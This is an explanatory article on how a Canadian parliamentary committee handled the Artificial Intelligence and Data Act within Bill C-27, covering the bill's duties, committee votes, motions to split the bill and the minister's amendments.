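# The House of Commons Industry Committee and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2023 to 2025

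## The bill, the committee and its chair

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on the design, development and use of AI systems in the private sector. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, most of which dealt with consumer privacy. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU, or "the committee") began studying the whole bill in September 2023. A year later its members were still debating clause 2, in the privacy part. The bill died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and kills every government bill that has not passed.

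### Three laws in one bill

Bill C-27 reintroduced, with changes, the two privacy laws proposed in Bill C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. It also added AIDA. C-11 had contained no AI law, according to HillNotes' *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2025), a Library of Parliament briefing.

Part 1 would have replaced the private-sector privacy rules of 2000 with a Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Part 2 would have set up a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal to review the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose the penalties the Commissioner recommended. Part 3 was AIDA, and a short fourth part covered only the bill's coming into force.

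Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022), in *Bill C-27*, a summary for parliamentarians, describe a bill of 40 clauses, with the entire privacy law, about 130 sections, in clause 2 and the entire AI law in clause 39. This layout turned out to matter, because a committee that took the clauses in order would reach AI next to last.

### What AIDA would have required

AIDA placed its main duties on anyone responsible for a "high-impact system", meaning anyone who designed it, developed it or made it available for use. It applied to trade across provincial or national borders. It did not apply to government institutions or to anything under the control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment.

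A company would first have had to work out whether its system was high-impact. If it was, the company would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risk of harm or "biased output", and then check that they worked. Harm meant physical or psychological harm to a person, damage to their property, or their economic loss. Biased output meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that disadvantaged someone without justification on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. The company would also have had to keep records of its reasoning and publish a plain-language description of the system. If using the system caused "material harm", or was likely to, the company would have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

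The bill made the minister responsible for enforcement. The minister could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense and require changes afterwards. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it. Charland and colleagues explain that the minister could also designate a senior official as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but did not have to, and that the commissioner would have held only the powers the minister chose to delegate.

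A company that broke its duties risked a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, after conviction on indictment (the more serious kind of prosecution). Graver conduct had its own offences:

- possessing personal information for use in an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from a crime;
- releasing a system, knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about it, where the harm then happened;
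- releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, where the loss then happened.

The maximum fine for these offences was higher, at $25 million or 5% of revenue, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

The bill left much of the rest to regulations, most of them to be made by cabinet after it passed. These would have set the criteria for a high-impact system, the meaning of "material harm" and the whole scheme of administrative penalties. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, pointed out to the committee on 28 September 2023, as recorded in the House of Commons' *Evidence Number 087* (2023), that cabinet could also decide by regulation what counted as a justification for an otherwise discriminatory AI decision. Cabinet would even have chosen the date the act took effect. Members of Parliament therefore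 had a fairly detailed list of duties but could not tell from the bill which systems those duties would apply to.

### Two votes at second reading

At second reading, the House votes on a bill in principle and sends it to a committee. For Bill C-27 this took two votes, both on 24 April 2023. The House of Commons' *Journals No. 183* (2023) record votes of 205 to 109 for Parts 1 and 2, and 203 to 112 for Part 3, which was AIDA.

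The New Democrats asked for separate votes on 22 November 2022, when their member for New Westminster—Burnaby invoked a rule that lets the Speaker divide the vote on a bill that joins unrelated matters. The Conservatives agreed with him. The government replied that privacy ran through all three parts, and that members who considered AI separately would miss the risks it created for personal information. In a ruling of 28 November, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2022), the Speaker accepted that the parts shared a broad theme but found only one cross-reference between AIDA and the rest of the bill, a shared definition of "personal information". The Speaker judged this too weak a connection and divided the vote. The ruling applied only to voting, so the bill reached the committee in one piece, and members there kept asking to split it.

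The Liberals, the Bloc Québécois, the New Democrats and the Greens supported both halves, and the Conservatives opposed both. The result on Part 3 was slightly narrower, but the name lists show little extra doubt about AI regulation. Only one member, the independent Kevin Vuong, supported the privacy half but opposed the AI half. The rest of the difference comes from five members who voted in one division and missed the other.

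After second reading, a committee hears witnesses and then begins clause-by-clause, the stage at which members debate, amend and vote on each clause in order. The committee then reports the bill to the House, which must pass it at third reading before the Senate does the same. Ministers do not move amendments in committee. Francis Drouin, a Liberal filling in on 28 September 2023, made this point in defence of François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for the bill. Brian Masse of the NDP answered that a minister's department drafts the government's amendments, whichever member moves them.

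Clause-by-clause review can be slow even when everybody agrees. At a meeting of just under two hours on 22 May 2024, members considered a Conservative definition of "sensitive" information (minutes in House of Commons, *INDU Committee Meeting*, 2024). They accepted a Bloc change that removed the contents of a person's electronic devices, then a Conservative change that added location data, and passed the result 11 to 0. A second definition passed by the same margin. The next amendment concerned the tribunal, and members were still debating it in September.

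### Five votes against six

The committee had twelve seats. The House of Commons membership list from August 2024 shows six Liberals, four Conservatives, one Bloc member and one NDP member. The chair, Joël Lightbound, was a Liberal and could vote only to break a tie. That left five Liberals and six opposition members as regular voters, and the eleven names in the recorded votes of 22 May 2024 have the same party split.

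To win a contested vote, the government needed one opposition member to vote with it or abstain. An abstention made a tie and gave Lightbound, as chair, a casting vote, which he used on 17 October 2023 in the dispute over the minister's amendments. The Conservatives had four votes and needed both the Bloc member and the New Democrat for a majority. Both joined them repeatedly in the autumn of 2023. When the Liberals tried to shut down debate on Conservative motions on 28 September and 17 October, they lost 6 to 5 each time.

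Rick Perkins, a Nova Scotian, led for the Conservatives. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023) lists him as the party's industry critic and a vice-chair of the committee. He had voted against AIDA at second reading, while Masse, who sat for Windsor West in Ontario, had voted for it. By his own count, Masse had spent 17 of his 21 years in Parliament on this committee.

Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, spoke for the government. A parliamentary secretary is a member of Parliament who assists a minister and represents him in committee. Masse disliked the arrangement on principle because it meant one person at the table had information the others lacked, though he said he meant no disrespect to Turnbull. Turnbull told the committee at the same meeting that he had no information they didn't have.

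Partway through the study, Jean-Denis Garon replaced Sébastien Lemire in the Bloc's seat, as the House's procedure committee had recommended in its *PROC Committee Report*. Lemire had also been second vice-chair, a post the rules reserve for an opposition party other than the largest. The industry committee elected Garon to that post at meeting 107, on 31 January 2024, after Chris Bittle, a Liberal, nominated him. Lemire and Garon had both voted for AIDA at second reading.

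Conservatives Brad Vis and Ryan Williams still sat on the committee in August 2024, alongside their party colleagues Perkins and Bernard Généreux. The House of Commons' *Evidence Number 134* (2024) records that on 19 September Lightbound welcomed two new Conservative members, Michelle Rempel Garner and Jeremy Patzer, who had both served on the committee before. Rempel Garner, a former minister of state, said she had been working with colleagues on AI for a couple of years.

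None of the committee's three officers kept their posts after the 2025 election. According to the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Meeting*, the new committee chose Ben Carr as chair on 16 June 2025, with Raquel Dancho and Gabriel Ste-Marie as vice-chairs. Garon became second vice-chair of the finance committee on Turnbull's motion.

### Lightbound in the chair

Lightbound, who represented Louis-Hébert in Quebec, had chaired the committee since its first meeting in that Parliament. The committee was so closely divided that even the chair's minor rulings could decide important outcomes, and one of those rulings concerned a disputed vote.

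On 28 September 2023 the committee debated a Conservative motion to make Champagne hand over amendments he had described two days earlier. Perkins proposed adding a sentence to pause the study of the bill until the minister produced them. During the roll call on that addition, Sonia Sidhu, a Liberal, said yes and then asked to change her vote to no. The clerk had already recorded a no, but Perkins protested that she had clearly said yes. When Lightbound questioned her, Sidhu explained that she had said yes to acknowledge her name and had then voted against. Lightbound, also a Liberal, ruled that her yes stood because in a roll call the answer to one's name is the vote. He then asked the other members to let her change it, calling the whole thing "a bit silly" when they all knew her intention. They consented unanimously, and the addition failed.

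Masse had announced that he would support pausing the study, and Lemire that he would oppose it. If the remaining members voted with their parties, Sidhu's yes made the vote six to five in favour of the pause. Any one Conservative could have prevented this by refusing consent, but none did. Masse, who was harshly criticizing the government that afternoon, commended Lightbound for the way he had handled the matter. Lightbound had joked a little earlier that he might go grey before the committee reached clause-by-clause review.

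Lightbound made a clear mistake on 17 October. Perkins had just finished reading out a long motion and asked whether he should speak to it now or let it sit. Lightbound gave the floor to Turnbull, who moved to adjourn the debate, a motion that the committee must vote on without discussion. "I'm sorry, Rick. I thought you were done," Lightbound told Perkins, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence Number 089* (2023). Perkins tried to challenge the ruling, and a Conservative colleague complained that she had had her hand up. Lightbound conceded that the error might be his but held that, having recognized Turnbull, he had to put the motion to a vote. The mistake favoured the government for a few minutes, but the Liberals lost the vote, and Perkins got the floor back and spoke at length.

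Lightbound had to leave meeting 107 early to speak to a bill in the House, so he asked for unanimous consent for Masse to chair the rest of the meeting (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*). Nobody objected, although Masse was an opposition member and the committee was studying a government bill. The committee's agenda was crowded, and after the AI witnesses the same meeting heard from the former head of Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federally funded foundation that the committee was investigating.

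The one serious complaint about how Lightbound ran meetings also came from Masse. On 19 September 2024 he said that a Conservative member, whom he did not name, had been "abusive" at the previous meeting and had switched the microphone on and off at will, and that Lightbound had been unable to stop it. Masse did not accuse Lightbound of taking sides. He had meant to bring a procedural motion about the incident but said he would hold it back because the Conservatives who had now joined had a good record on the committee. Lightbound did not respond to the complaint and turned to which motion the committee had to deal with first. At the same meeting, Garon called him a patient man.

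Lightbound voted for AIDA at second reading, along with the rest of his party. On 28 September 2023, while members on every side called the bill important or flawed, he kept to procedure and gave no opinion on its merits.

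## What each party wanted done with the AI part

The four parties on the committee disagreed about whether AIDA was worth repairing and whether it belonged in the same bill as a privacy law. The Conservatives, the New Democrats and the Bloc all came to favour taking AIDA out of the bill, while the Liberals wanted to keep it in and amend it. None of the four argued for leaving AI unregulated.

### The Conservatives

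Perkins made the party's case in the House on 15 June 2023, two months after second reading. He said the Liberals had revived their old privacy bill and "bolted on" an unrelated AI law (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*). He also said the government meant to regulate AI without knowing what it was. He called it "a total usurping of Parliament" that the minister would define AI, decide whether a company had broken the rules and then fine the company.

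He was partly right. AIDA did define an AI system, and the largest fines required a conviction in court. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, so the minister would still have enforced a law whose scope the government could set after Parliament had voted. The detail elsewhere in the bill did not answer that complaint.

Perkins preferred what he took to be the American and British approach, in which existing regulators handle AI in the fields they know. A transport department, for example, would deal with AI in cars. He thought a "grand central agency" under the industry department would drive jobs and investment out of Canada. His colleague Dan Albas added that the bill exempted government but threatened businesses with a criminal offence without explaining what that meant.

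Perkins also argued that AIDA could send a researcher to prison for what somebody else later did with a system. The bill partly supports this. Prison applied only to the graver offences, and the relevant one was knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that went on to cause serious harm. That harm could come from another person's use, as Perkins said, but a researcher who released a system in good faith, with no reason to expect serious harm, would not have committed the offence. In hard cases, the question would have been whether the release was reckless, especially for general-purpose systems, whose developers know that some users will misuse them.

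In April 2024 he claimed that the amended text would cover online misinformation, which was also half right. The minister's amendments would have treated AI systems that moderate or rank content on online platforms as high-impact, so a social media company would have had duties for the software that chooses what people see. But those duties concerned harm and biased output, and a false statement did not in itself meet the act's definition of harm. A company might have had to deal with misinformation that injured somebody, but the act gave the minister no general power to decide what was true.

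Other Conservatives thought AIDA did too little. Ryan Williams, who moved all three of the party's motions to split the bill, complained in June 2023 that it dealt with harm to individuals and ignored collective harms, such as threats to democracy and the environment. He also objected that it left out high-impact uses of AI by government. (ChatGPT had helped with his speech, he said.)

Michelle Rempel Garner went further on 30 November 2023, the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. According to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, she compared AIDA to a set of rules for scribes introduced after the printing press had spread around the world, and the public release of ChatGPT to releasing a drug without clinical trials. She wanted the government to start again, consult civil society, universities and industry, and coordinate more closely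 with the European Union and the United States. The subjects she listed as missing included the low-paid workers who help to train language models, the use of other people's intellectual property in training, deepfakes, lost jobs and autonomous weapons.

She exaggerated AIDA's age, at one point saying it came two years before ChatGPT. The government introduced it about five months before ChatGPT's release, although officials must have started drafting it earlier. Her main point still holds, because nobody wrote the 2022 text with a mass-market chatbot in mind.

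The same day, Williams said that about three weeks earlier he had asked seven committee witnesses to rate AIDA out of ten, and six had given it a one. Seven people is a small sample, and the scores do not distinguish those who found the act too strict from those who found it too weak. The Conservatives were divided in the same way. Perkins and Albas feared a law that would push companies to the United States, while Rempel Garner's list implied a much broader law. They could all support splitting the bill without resolving that disagreement.

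### The New Democrats

Masse objected mainly to the process. In the House on 7 March 2023, according to openparliament.ca's transcripts, he said that AI was new and required different processes. He pointed out that members were debating how to regulate it for the first time, and asked whether it should have had "an entirely separate process". An earlier version of the privacy parts had already been before the House. That May he suggested a special committee on AI, assisted by a panel of experts.

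Masse's party still voted for AIDA at second reading. He wanted AI regulation, but only after privacy had been dealt with, and he wanted a strong Privacy Commissioner whom political appointees could not overrule. He explained his position most fully in a speech on 10 December 2024, transcribed in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*. He said that he had asked the minister in 2022 to separate the bill, and that the Liberals had refused because lobbyists and large technology companies supported the combined version. He suspected that the government had deliberately joined privacy and AI to weaken privacy rights while attention was on AI, but he offered no direct evidence of this motive. Combining them did mean, as he complained, that a member who wanted better privacy law had to deal with AIDA too.

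Masse cited considerable outside support. In a joint letter sent to the minister on 24 April 2024, organizations and individuals asked the government to take AIDA back for meaningful public consultation and redrafting. Masse read out the names of 23 organizations behind the letter and said another 34 individuals had joined them. The organizations were an unusual mix that included Amnesty International's Canadian section, several civil liberties groups, a large public-sector union, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute and the Firearms Institute for Rational Education. He also cited an article in *The Hill Times*, a newspaper about Parliament, in which Andrew Clement wrote that the government had drafted AIDA too hastily and skipped the normal public consultation. Clement wanted AIDA separated from the rest of the bill and substantially reworked, with the European Union's AI Act as one model.

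Masse took all this as a consensus that the legislation was a "complete and utter disaster", but he was combining different requests. The joint letter, as he described it, asked for a new text. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, which he also cited, wanted AI and privacy in separate bills, as did the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic, so that each would receive its own scrutiny. Splitting the bill would have left AIDA's text unchanged and let the privacy law go ahead while members decided whether to amend, replace or drop the AI law. Masse's allies would probably have disagreed about which to do.

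### The Bloc Québécois

Lemire's best-known objection was that "the bill was outdated as soon as it was introduced", because ChatGPT appeared right afterward. He said this in the December 2024 debate, about a year after leaving the committee, and asked why the government had not brought in a new version when the committee could already see the shortcomings. While on the committee, he had also objected to relying on a voluntary industry code, and pressed for the bill to protect creators' copyright and leave room for Law 25, Quebec's own privacy law.

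Garon, Lemire's successor, favoured dividing the bill. Both men voted in November 2023 and May 2024 to let debate on a split continue.

A third Bloc member, René Villemure, made the sharpest criticism of AIDA as self-regulation. He said in December 2024 that this was "like asking a fox to guard the henhouse", and that the bill fell short of the European legislation he considered the gold standard. Self-regulation was a partly fair description, since AIDA relied on companies to examine their own systems first, but the minister could check afterwards and step in.

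### The government

Turnbull argued that Canada should pass one framework now and amend it as needed, and that the details could go into regulations after consultation. On this view, the flexibility Perkins attacked was the act's main advantage, because a government can change regulations faster than Parliament can pass a new law. Either side could cite ChatGPT as evidence, either of how quickly a detailed statute might go out of date or of how much Parliament would hand over to cabinet by passing only a framework.

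Kevin Lamoureux, parliamentary secretary to the government House leader, usually spoke for the government in the House. He called the approach "holistic" and said good regulations needed a framework in law. He also denied that a long list of government amendments proved the bill was bad. When Williams complained in May 2024 that the government had brought 55 amendments to its own bill, Lamoureux answered that Stephen Harper's Conservative government had amended its bills in committee too. Williams replied that he did not think Harper had ever brought that many to one bill. The exchange is in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #314 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*.

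The Liberals also doubted that the Conservatives wanted any version to pass. According to openparliament.ca, Turnbull told the Conservatives in committee that they were bringing a new motion every week, on a timeline that seemed designed to delay Bill C-27. The Conservatives had voted against both halves of the bill at second reading.

### Four motions to split the bill

In November 2022, on the day the Speaker divided the second-reading vote, one opposition member said this was not enough because the committee might be unable to study AI "in a concentrated fashion" (openparliament.ca). A committee cannot divide a bill on its own, so members who wanted a split had to ask the House for the power, and they tried to do so four times.

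| Date | Mover | Proposed bills | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2023 | Williams, Conservative | Three: privacy law; tribunal; AIDA | Time ran out |
| 30 November 2023 | Williams, Conservative | Two: privacy law and tribunal; AIDA | House voted 171 to 145 to move to other business |
| 21 May 2024 | Williams, Conservative | Two: privacy law; tribunal and AIDA | House voted 172 to 145 to move to other business |
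| 10 December 2024 | Masse, NDP | Two: privacy law and tribunal; AIDA | Time ran out |

The House did not vote on the split itself on any of these days. The motions would only have allowed the committee to divide the bill, but the opposition had six of the committee's eleven regular votes and could then have divided it.

The June 2023 motion (House of Commons, *Journals No. 214*, 2023) came up about forty minutes before members' statements at two o'clock. Lamoureux accused the Conservatives of using it to block a child care bill that he thought needed only about twenty more minutes. Yves Perron of the Bloc agreed that it was a stunt to delay the agenda, but he also blamed the government for managing its schedule badly and not talking to the other parties. He saw the argument for dividing Bill C-27 but said that the decision was up to the committee. The committee could make that decision only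 once the House had given permission, which was the purpose of the motion. Perkins answered that the government had itself waited months before bringing the bill to debate.

In November 2023 the Conservatives weakened their own case when Rempel Garner ended her speech by moving to adjourn the debate. The recorded vote took about 45 minutes. The House of Commons' *Journals No. 259* (2023) show that she lost, 203 to 112, with the Bloc and the New Democrats against her. She then told Lamoureux that adjourning would have allowed the House to vote on the split. But adjourning a debate postpones it, and members who want a vote can instead move "that this question be now put". Whatever she intended, her motion used up time and lent some support to the Liberal charge that the Conservatives were stalling. Lamoureux then moved that the House proceed to the orders of the day, meaning the government's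 own business, and won.

The May 2024 motion, recorded in the House of Commons' *Journals No. 314* (2024), was different in a way that Williams's speech did not make clear. He seemed to describe a privacy bill that included the tribunal and a separate AI bill. The written motion grouped the tribunal with AIDA, which would have let the privacy law go ahead without the tribunal. Williams also said that the AI part was so flawed it was holding up the privacy part. AIDA had taken up witnesses' time, but the committee was still working on the privacy definitions and was far from reaching AIDA. Lamoureux again moved to proceed to the orders of the day and won by nearly the same margin.

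### Why three parties could not do it

The New Democrats decided both votes. In November 2023, 21 of them, including Masse, voted with the Liberals to move on. Only one New Democrat, Carol Hughes, joined the Conservatives and the Bloc. If the 21 had voted the other way, the government would have lost by 166 to 150. In May 2024, 22 New Democrats, again including Masse, voted to move on. If they had voted the other way, the government would have lost by 167 to 150.

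Masse had wanted a separate AI bill since 2022, but the New Democrats probably voted as they did partly because of what came next on the agenda. On 30 November the House went to a motion to bring in the government's fall economic measures, and most New Democrats voted for it. On 21 May it went to a motion limiting debate on the budget bill, which they also supported. At the time, the NDP had an agreement to keep the minority Liberal government in office in return for action on NDP priorities. Supporting Williams would have meant delaying these motions for a debate the Conservatives controlled.

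In December 2024, Masse told Lemire that the two of them had discussed splitting the bill as a "backstop or a fail-safe" while they were trying to repair it. He said the government had proved stubborn and, looking back, "maybe we should have been more forceful instead of trying to co-operate". The Conservatives had offered him that fallback before he had given up on negotiating.

The House of Commons' *Journals No. 386* (2024) show that Masse's motion of 10 December proposed dividing the bill in exactly the same way as the proposal he had voted to set aside in November 2023. The House reached the motion at about a quarter past one, after a long debate on a Conservative motion about a public accounts report. Bloc members spoke warmly of Masse's effort, but no Conservative took part. Lamoureux was still speaking when time ran out at two o'clock, and Parliament was prorogued the following month.

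That day, Lamoureux told Masse that a split "could ultimately prevent one aspect from being able to pass". In May he had said more bluntly that the Conservatives would have two bills to filibuster instead of one. His concern had some basis, because two bills would need separate votes at every later stage in the House and again in the Senate, and a minority government has trouble finding time for even one bill.

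AIDA was almost certainly the half of the bill at risk. Masse wanted the privacy part to go first, Rempel Garner wanted the government to start over, and Williams suggested that AIDA might return as a new law. They were willing to lose the existing text and may have wanted to. The government could protect AIDA by keeping it attached to a privacy law that the other parties wanted, but only by delaying the privacy law until AIDA could pass too.

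## The minister's unpublished amendments and the order of witnesses

Champagne opened the committee's study on 26 September 2023 by announcing that the government would change its bill. He listed eight amendments, three on privacy and five on AI, and urged members to pay particular attention to that part of his speech. He did not provide the text of any amendment, and the resulting dispute took up most of the next two meetings on the bill.

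### Eight amendments, no text

The privacy amendments would recognize privacy as a fundamental right, strengthen the protection of children, and give the Privacy Commissioner more room to reach agreements with companies that had broken the law. On AI, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Champagne promised to:

- define the classes of system that would count as high-impact;
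- create separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT;
- distinguish the duties of those who develop AI from the duties of those who deploy it;
- clarify and strengthen the role of the AI and Data Commissioner;
- bring key definitions closer to those of the European Union's AI Act and of other advanced economies.

Perkins asked Champagne to table the amendments that day so that witnesses could discuss them. Champagne said he intended to but did not know the procedure. When a Liberal member began asking about the amendments, Masse interrupted to ask whether they were legal drafts or ideas. Champagne later promised to send a letter with more detail, and then the wording "as quickly as possible".

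It is hard to tell how much of the amendments Champagne had ready. On 28 September Lemire read from a transcript in which Champagne mentioned a draft "that I already have". Turnbull insisted the same afternoon that no finished amendments existed. Champagne probably had an agreed policy but no final legal wording. On 17 October Mark Schaan, a senior official at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for the bill, could still say only where the word "fundamental" would probably go. Turnbull therefore seems to have been right about the drafting, but Champagne's statement had given members good reason to expect a document.

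### The five-day order

Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, came to the committee on 28 September with 15 recommendations. In his opening statement he welcomed the minister's apparent agreement on several points and said it would be important to see the details. Vis had the first turn to question him and used it to move a production order, a formal demand for the amendments and any briefing notes and memos about them, due within five business days. Members asked Dufresne no questions, and Lightbound apologized and let him leave about an hour and a quarter later.

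The House of Commons of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023) show that Lemire cast the deciding vote that afternoon, joining the five Liberals to defeat Perkins's proposal to pause the study, 6 to 5. Lightbound had pointed out that the committee had no meeting on the bill in the next five business days anyway, but Perkins answered that the minister might miss the deadline. Lemire wanted the documents too, but thought the committee had a responsibility to keep hearing witnesses.

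Turnbull then proposed an amendment to soften the order. It dropped the notes and memos, asked for the minister's amendments "when they are available" and invited him back to discuss them. Perkins objected that this would let the government withhold the texts until clause-by-clause review, and moved to restore the five-day deadline. This time Lemire sided with the opposition, and the deadline carried 6 to 5. Turnbull's amendment, with the deadline included, passed 10 to 0; Lemire was not listed on either side. The five Liberals then voted against the order as a whole, but it carried 6 to 5.

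Champagne replied on 3 October, within the deadline, but sent an outline of the amendments rather than their text. According to the motion Perkins brought two weeks later, Champagne wrote that officials were still drafting them with the Department of Justice.

### The casting vote

On 17 October Perkins said he could have accused the minister of breaching the committee's privileges but was offering a compromise. His motion had six parts:

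- a renewed invitation to Champagne, with a request for power to compel him if he refused;
- a summons for his deputy minister, Simon Kennedy;
- an order for the draft amendments by 19 October;
- an order for the minister's speaking notes, including the department's draft;
- an order to Parliament's own lawyers for any matching amendments they had drafted for Liberal members;
- a halt to all meetings on the bill until the witnesses had appeared and the documents had arrived.

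Masse wanted the amendments but not another appearance by the minister, which he compared to an "Abbott and Costello skit". His first proposed compromise, which Lightbound helped him word, removed the invitation to Champagne and replaced the demand on Parliament's lawyers with an order for the minister to produce the three privacy texts.

The vote tied 5 to 5. The House of Commons of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* list four Conservatives and Masse in favour and five Liberals against, with Lemire again in neither list. Lightbound used his casting vote against the amendment and gave no reason. The amendment's defeat did the government little good, because Perkins's original motion, including the halt to meetings, was still before the committee.

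Lemire then said he considered the request for the texts legitimate but would not vote to stop the hearings. He warned that he might vote differently if the material had not arrived by the following week. He was about to move to adjourn the debate but held off so that Williams could speak. Williams proposed dropping the halt to the hearings, and the change passed 6 to 5 with Lemire's vote.

With the halt gone, Masse tried again. He proposed removing everything except the demand for draft texts, limiting it to the privacy amendments in Part 1 and setting a deadline of Friday, 20 October. Members accepted these changes 11 to 0 and then passed the whole motion, also 11 to 0. The minutes list Lightbound among the eleven in the final vote and omit Viviane Lapointe, a Liberal who had voted on Masse's changes. This is probably a clerical error, because Lightbound, as chair, would vote only to break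 a tie.

Perkins noticed a problem with the new date. Dufresne was due back on Thursday, 19 October, but the committee had given the government until the next day to produce the texts that most concerned him.

### Should amendments come before testimony?

The opposition complained about the demands on witnesses' time as well as its own. Masse said that organizations were paying lawyers to draft proposals and staking their reputations on testimony about a "moving target". Perkins gave an example on 17 October (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2023). The purpose clause of the privacy law referred to an individual's right to privacy and an organization's need to use personal information. Adding "fundamental" before "right" might put privacy first, or it might leave the two equal, joined by "and". Schaan said that businesses' needs could not be met at the expense of the fundamental right,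 but Perkins replied that the clause would not contain those words.

The Liberals argued that the opposition had the process backwards. Drouin said committees normally hear evidence and use it to write amendments, and this committee had not even set a date for clause-by-clause review. Turnbull asked whether Perkins would submit his own amendments on the timeline he was demanding of the minister. Iqwinder Gaheer, another Liberal, complained that the government could not win, since the opposition would also have attacked a minister who refused to consider changes.

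Gaheer was right that witnesses would have known even less if the minister had kept quiet about his plans, and Perkins conceded that the committee would already have been hearing from witnesses if Champagne had only praised the bill. But Drouin's account of normal practice did not quite fit this case. Champagne had said which parts he meant to replace, so witnesses knew that some of their comments on the existing text might be useless, but not which ones. A full draft of the amendments would have solved this, and the government could still have changed its mind after testimony.

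### Privacy first, AI later

Before the dispute began, the committee had decided to start with privacy. Perkins told Champagne on 26 September that members had organized the next meetings mainly around Parts 1 and 2 and would come to AIDA later. He asked the minister to return at that point. The sequence followed the order of the bill.

It also made the October compromise possible. Perkins accepted that the AI amendments were more complicated and offered the government about six weeks to finish them if the privacy texts came first. The witnesses on 24 October were typical of the first phase. The House of Commons of Canada's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023) lists among them Daniel Therrien, a former Privacy Commissioner, two privacy lawyers and two representatives of the Canadian Anonymization Network.

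Champagne sent the text of his AI amendments on 28 November, six weeks after Perkins made his offer and nine weeks after the original announcement.

### What the November letter would have changed

The package from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) contained draft amendments and a guide to them, and it rewrote most of AIDA's central duties. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into a class listed in a schedule to the act. The first list had seven classes:

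1. decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. the use of biometric information to identify people, except to confirm identity with their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
5. health care and emergency services, except for medical devices covered by existing law;
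6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them;
7. assistance to police and other peace officers in law enforcement.

Cabinet could change the list by regulation, but it would have to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be and whether other laws already dealt with it. The exemption for government institutions would remain, but a company selling a high-impact system to the police or the courts across provincial or national borders would have to comply.

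The drafts also divided responsibility along the supply chain. The developer of a machine learning model meant for a high-impact system would have to take measures to address its data and bias, and prepare a "model card" describing the model. Whoever first released the finished system would have to assess foreseeable harms, test the safeguards and write an operating manual. The operator would have to keep the system under human oversight. If the system caused serious harm, or its safeguards against such harm failed, the operator would have to shut it down until the problem was fixed and report to the commissioner.

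Before releasing a general-purpose system, the developer would have to assess and reduce the risks, and a qualified third party would have to check its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the developer would have to make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognize the output as AI-made, if necessary with free software. Any AI system, general-purpose or not, that someone might reasonably mistake for a human would have to identify itself as AI, with an exception for some labelled consumer products.

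The AI and Data Commissioner would take over investigations from the minister and gain the power to conduct audits, enter business premises and test systems. The minister could ask for an audit, but the commissioner would have to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one. But the commissioner would still work inside ISED, and the minister would keep the power to order a company to fix a problem or withdraw a system.

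This addressed the complaint that Parliament could not tell what "high-impact" meant. It did much less about the reliance on regulations, since many of the new duties applied only "in accordance with the regulations", which the government would write later.

### The AI hearings

The hearings shifted gradually from privacy to AI. Some witnesses discussed AIDA in the autumn, and some later witnesses still discussed privacy. The table lists the main AI hearings and their best-known witnesses.

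| Date | Main witnesses | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | Alexander Jarvie, François Joli-Coeur, Scott Lamb, Carole Piovesan, David Young | Lawyers in private practice |
| December 2023 | Ana Brandusescu, Alexandre Shee | A McGill University researcher; an AI company executive |
| 31 January 2024 | Vass Bednar, Andrew Clement, Nicolas Papernot | Universities |
| 5 February 2024 | Yoshua Bengio, Elissa Strome, Ignacio Cofone | Research institutes and law |
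| Later in February 2024 | Jim Balsillie, large technology companies | Business |

The middle of this list was mostly academics and research institutes, and the large companies came near the end. Bengio was scientific director of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and Strome ran the national AI strategy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, according to the House of Commons of Canada. Balsillie, a former co-chief executive of the company behind BlackBerry, is hard to classify because he also campaigns for stronger data rights. Civil society groups appeared earlier. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association testified on 2 November, before the AI texts arrived, and acknowledged "procedural hurdles" to addressing the bill and its possible amendments in full (openparliament.ca).

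A tally attributed to Turnbull lists 86 witnesses, 20 meetings and 59 written briefs for the study. The figures are unconfirmed and do not separate the AI witnesses from the privacy witnesses.

### Testimony before and after the letter

The meeting of 9 November, 19 days before the letter, helps test the opposition's complaint. Five lawyers had the bill and the minister's outline to work from, and *Evidence* (House of Commons of Canada, 2023) shows that the four who commented on AIDA could say a good deal. Jarvie criticized the use of "inference" in the proposed definition of an AI system, while noting that "we also do not have the final wording". Joli-Coeur warned that a list of classes could catch systems posing only moderate risk and wanted the definition to include a test for risk of harm. Both comments still applied after the letter of 28 November, because the draft definition relied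 on inference and the list came without the test Joli-Coeur wanted.

Lamb used part of his five minutes to ask the committee to distinguish AI research from products released to the public, so that the law would not hold back research. The government was about to propose largely the same distinction in its November drafts, which applied the duties only once a system or model was on the market or in use. Piovesan supported the use of classes and asked for criteria to go with them. The drafts included criteria, but for cabinet to use when changing the list, so she might well have wanted to comment further.

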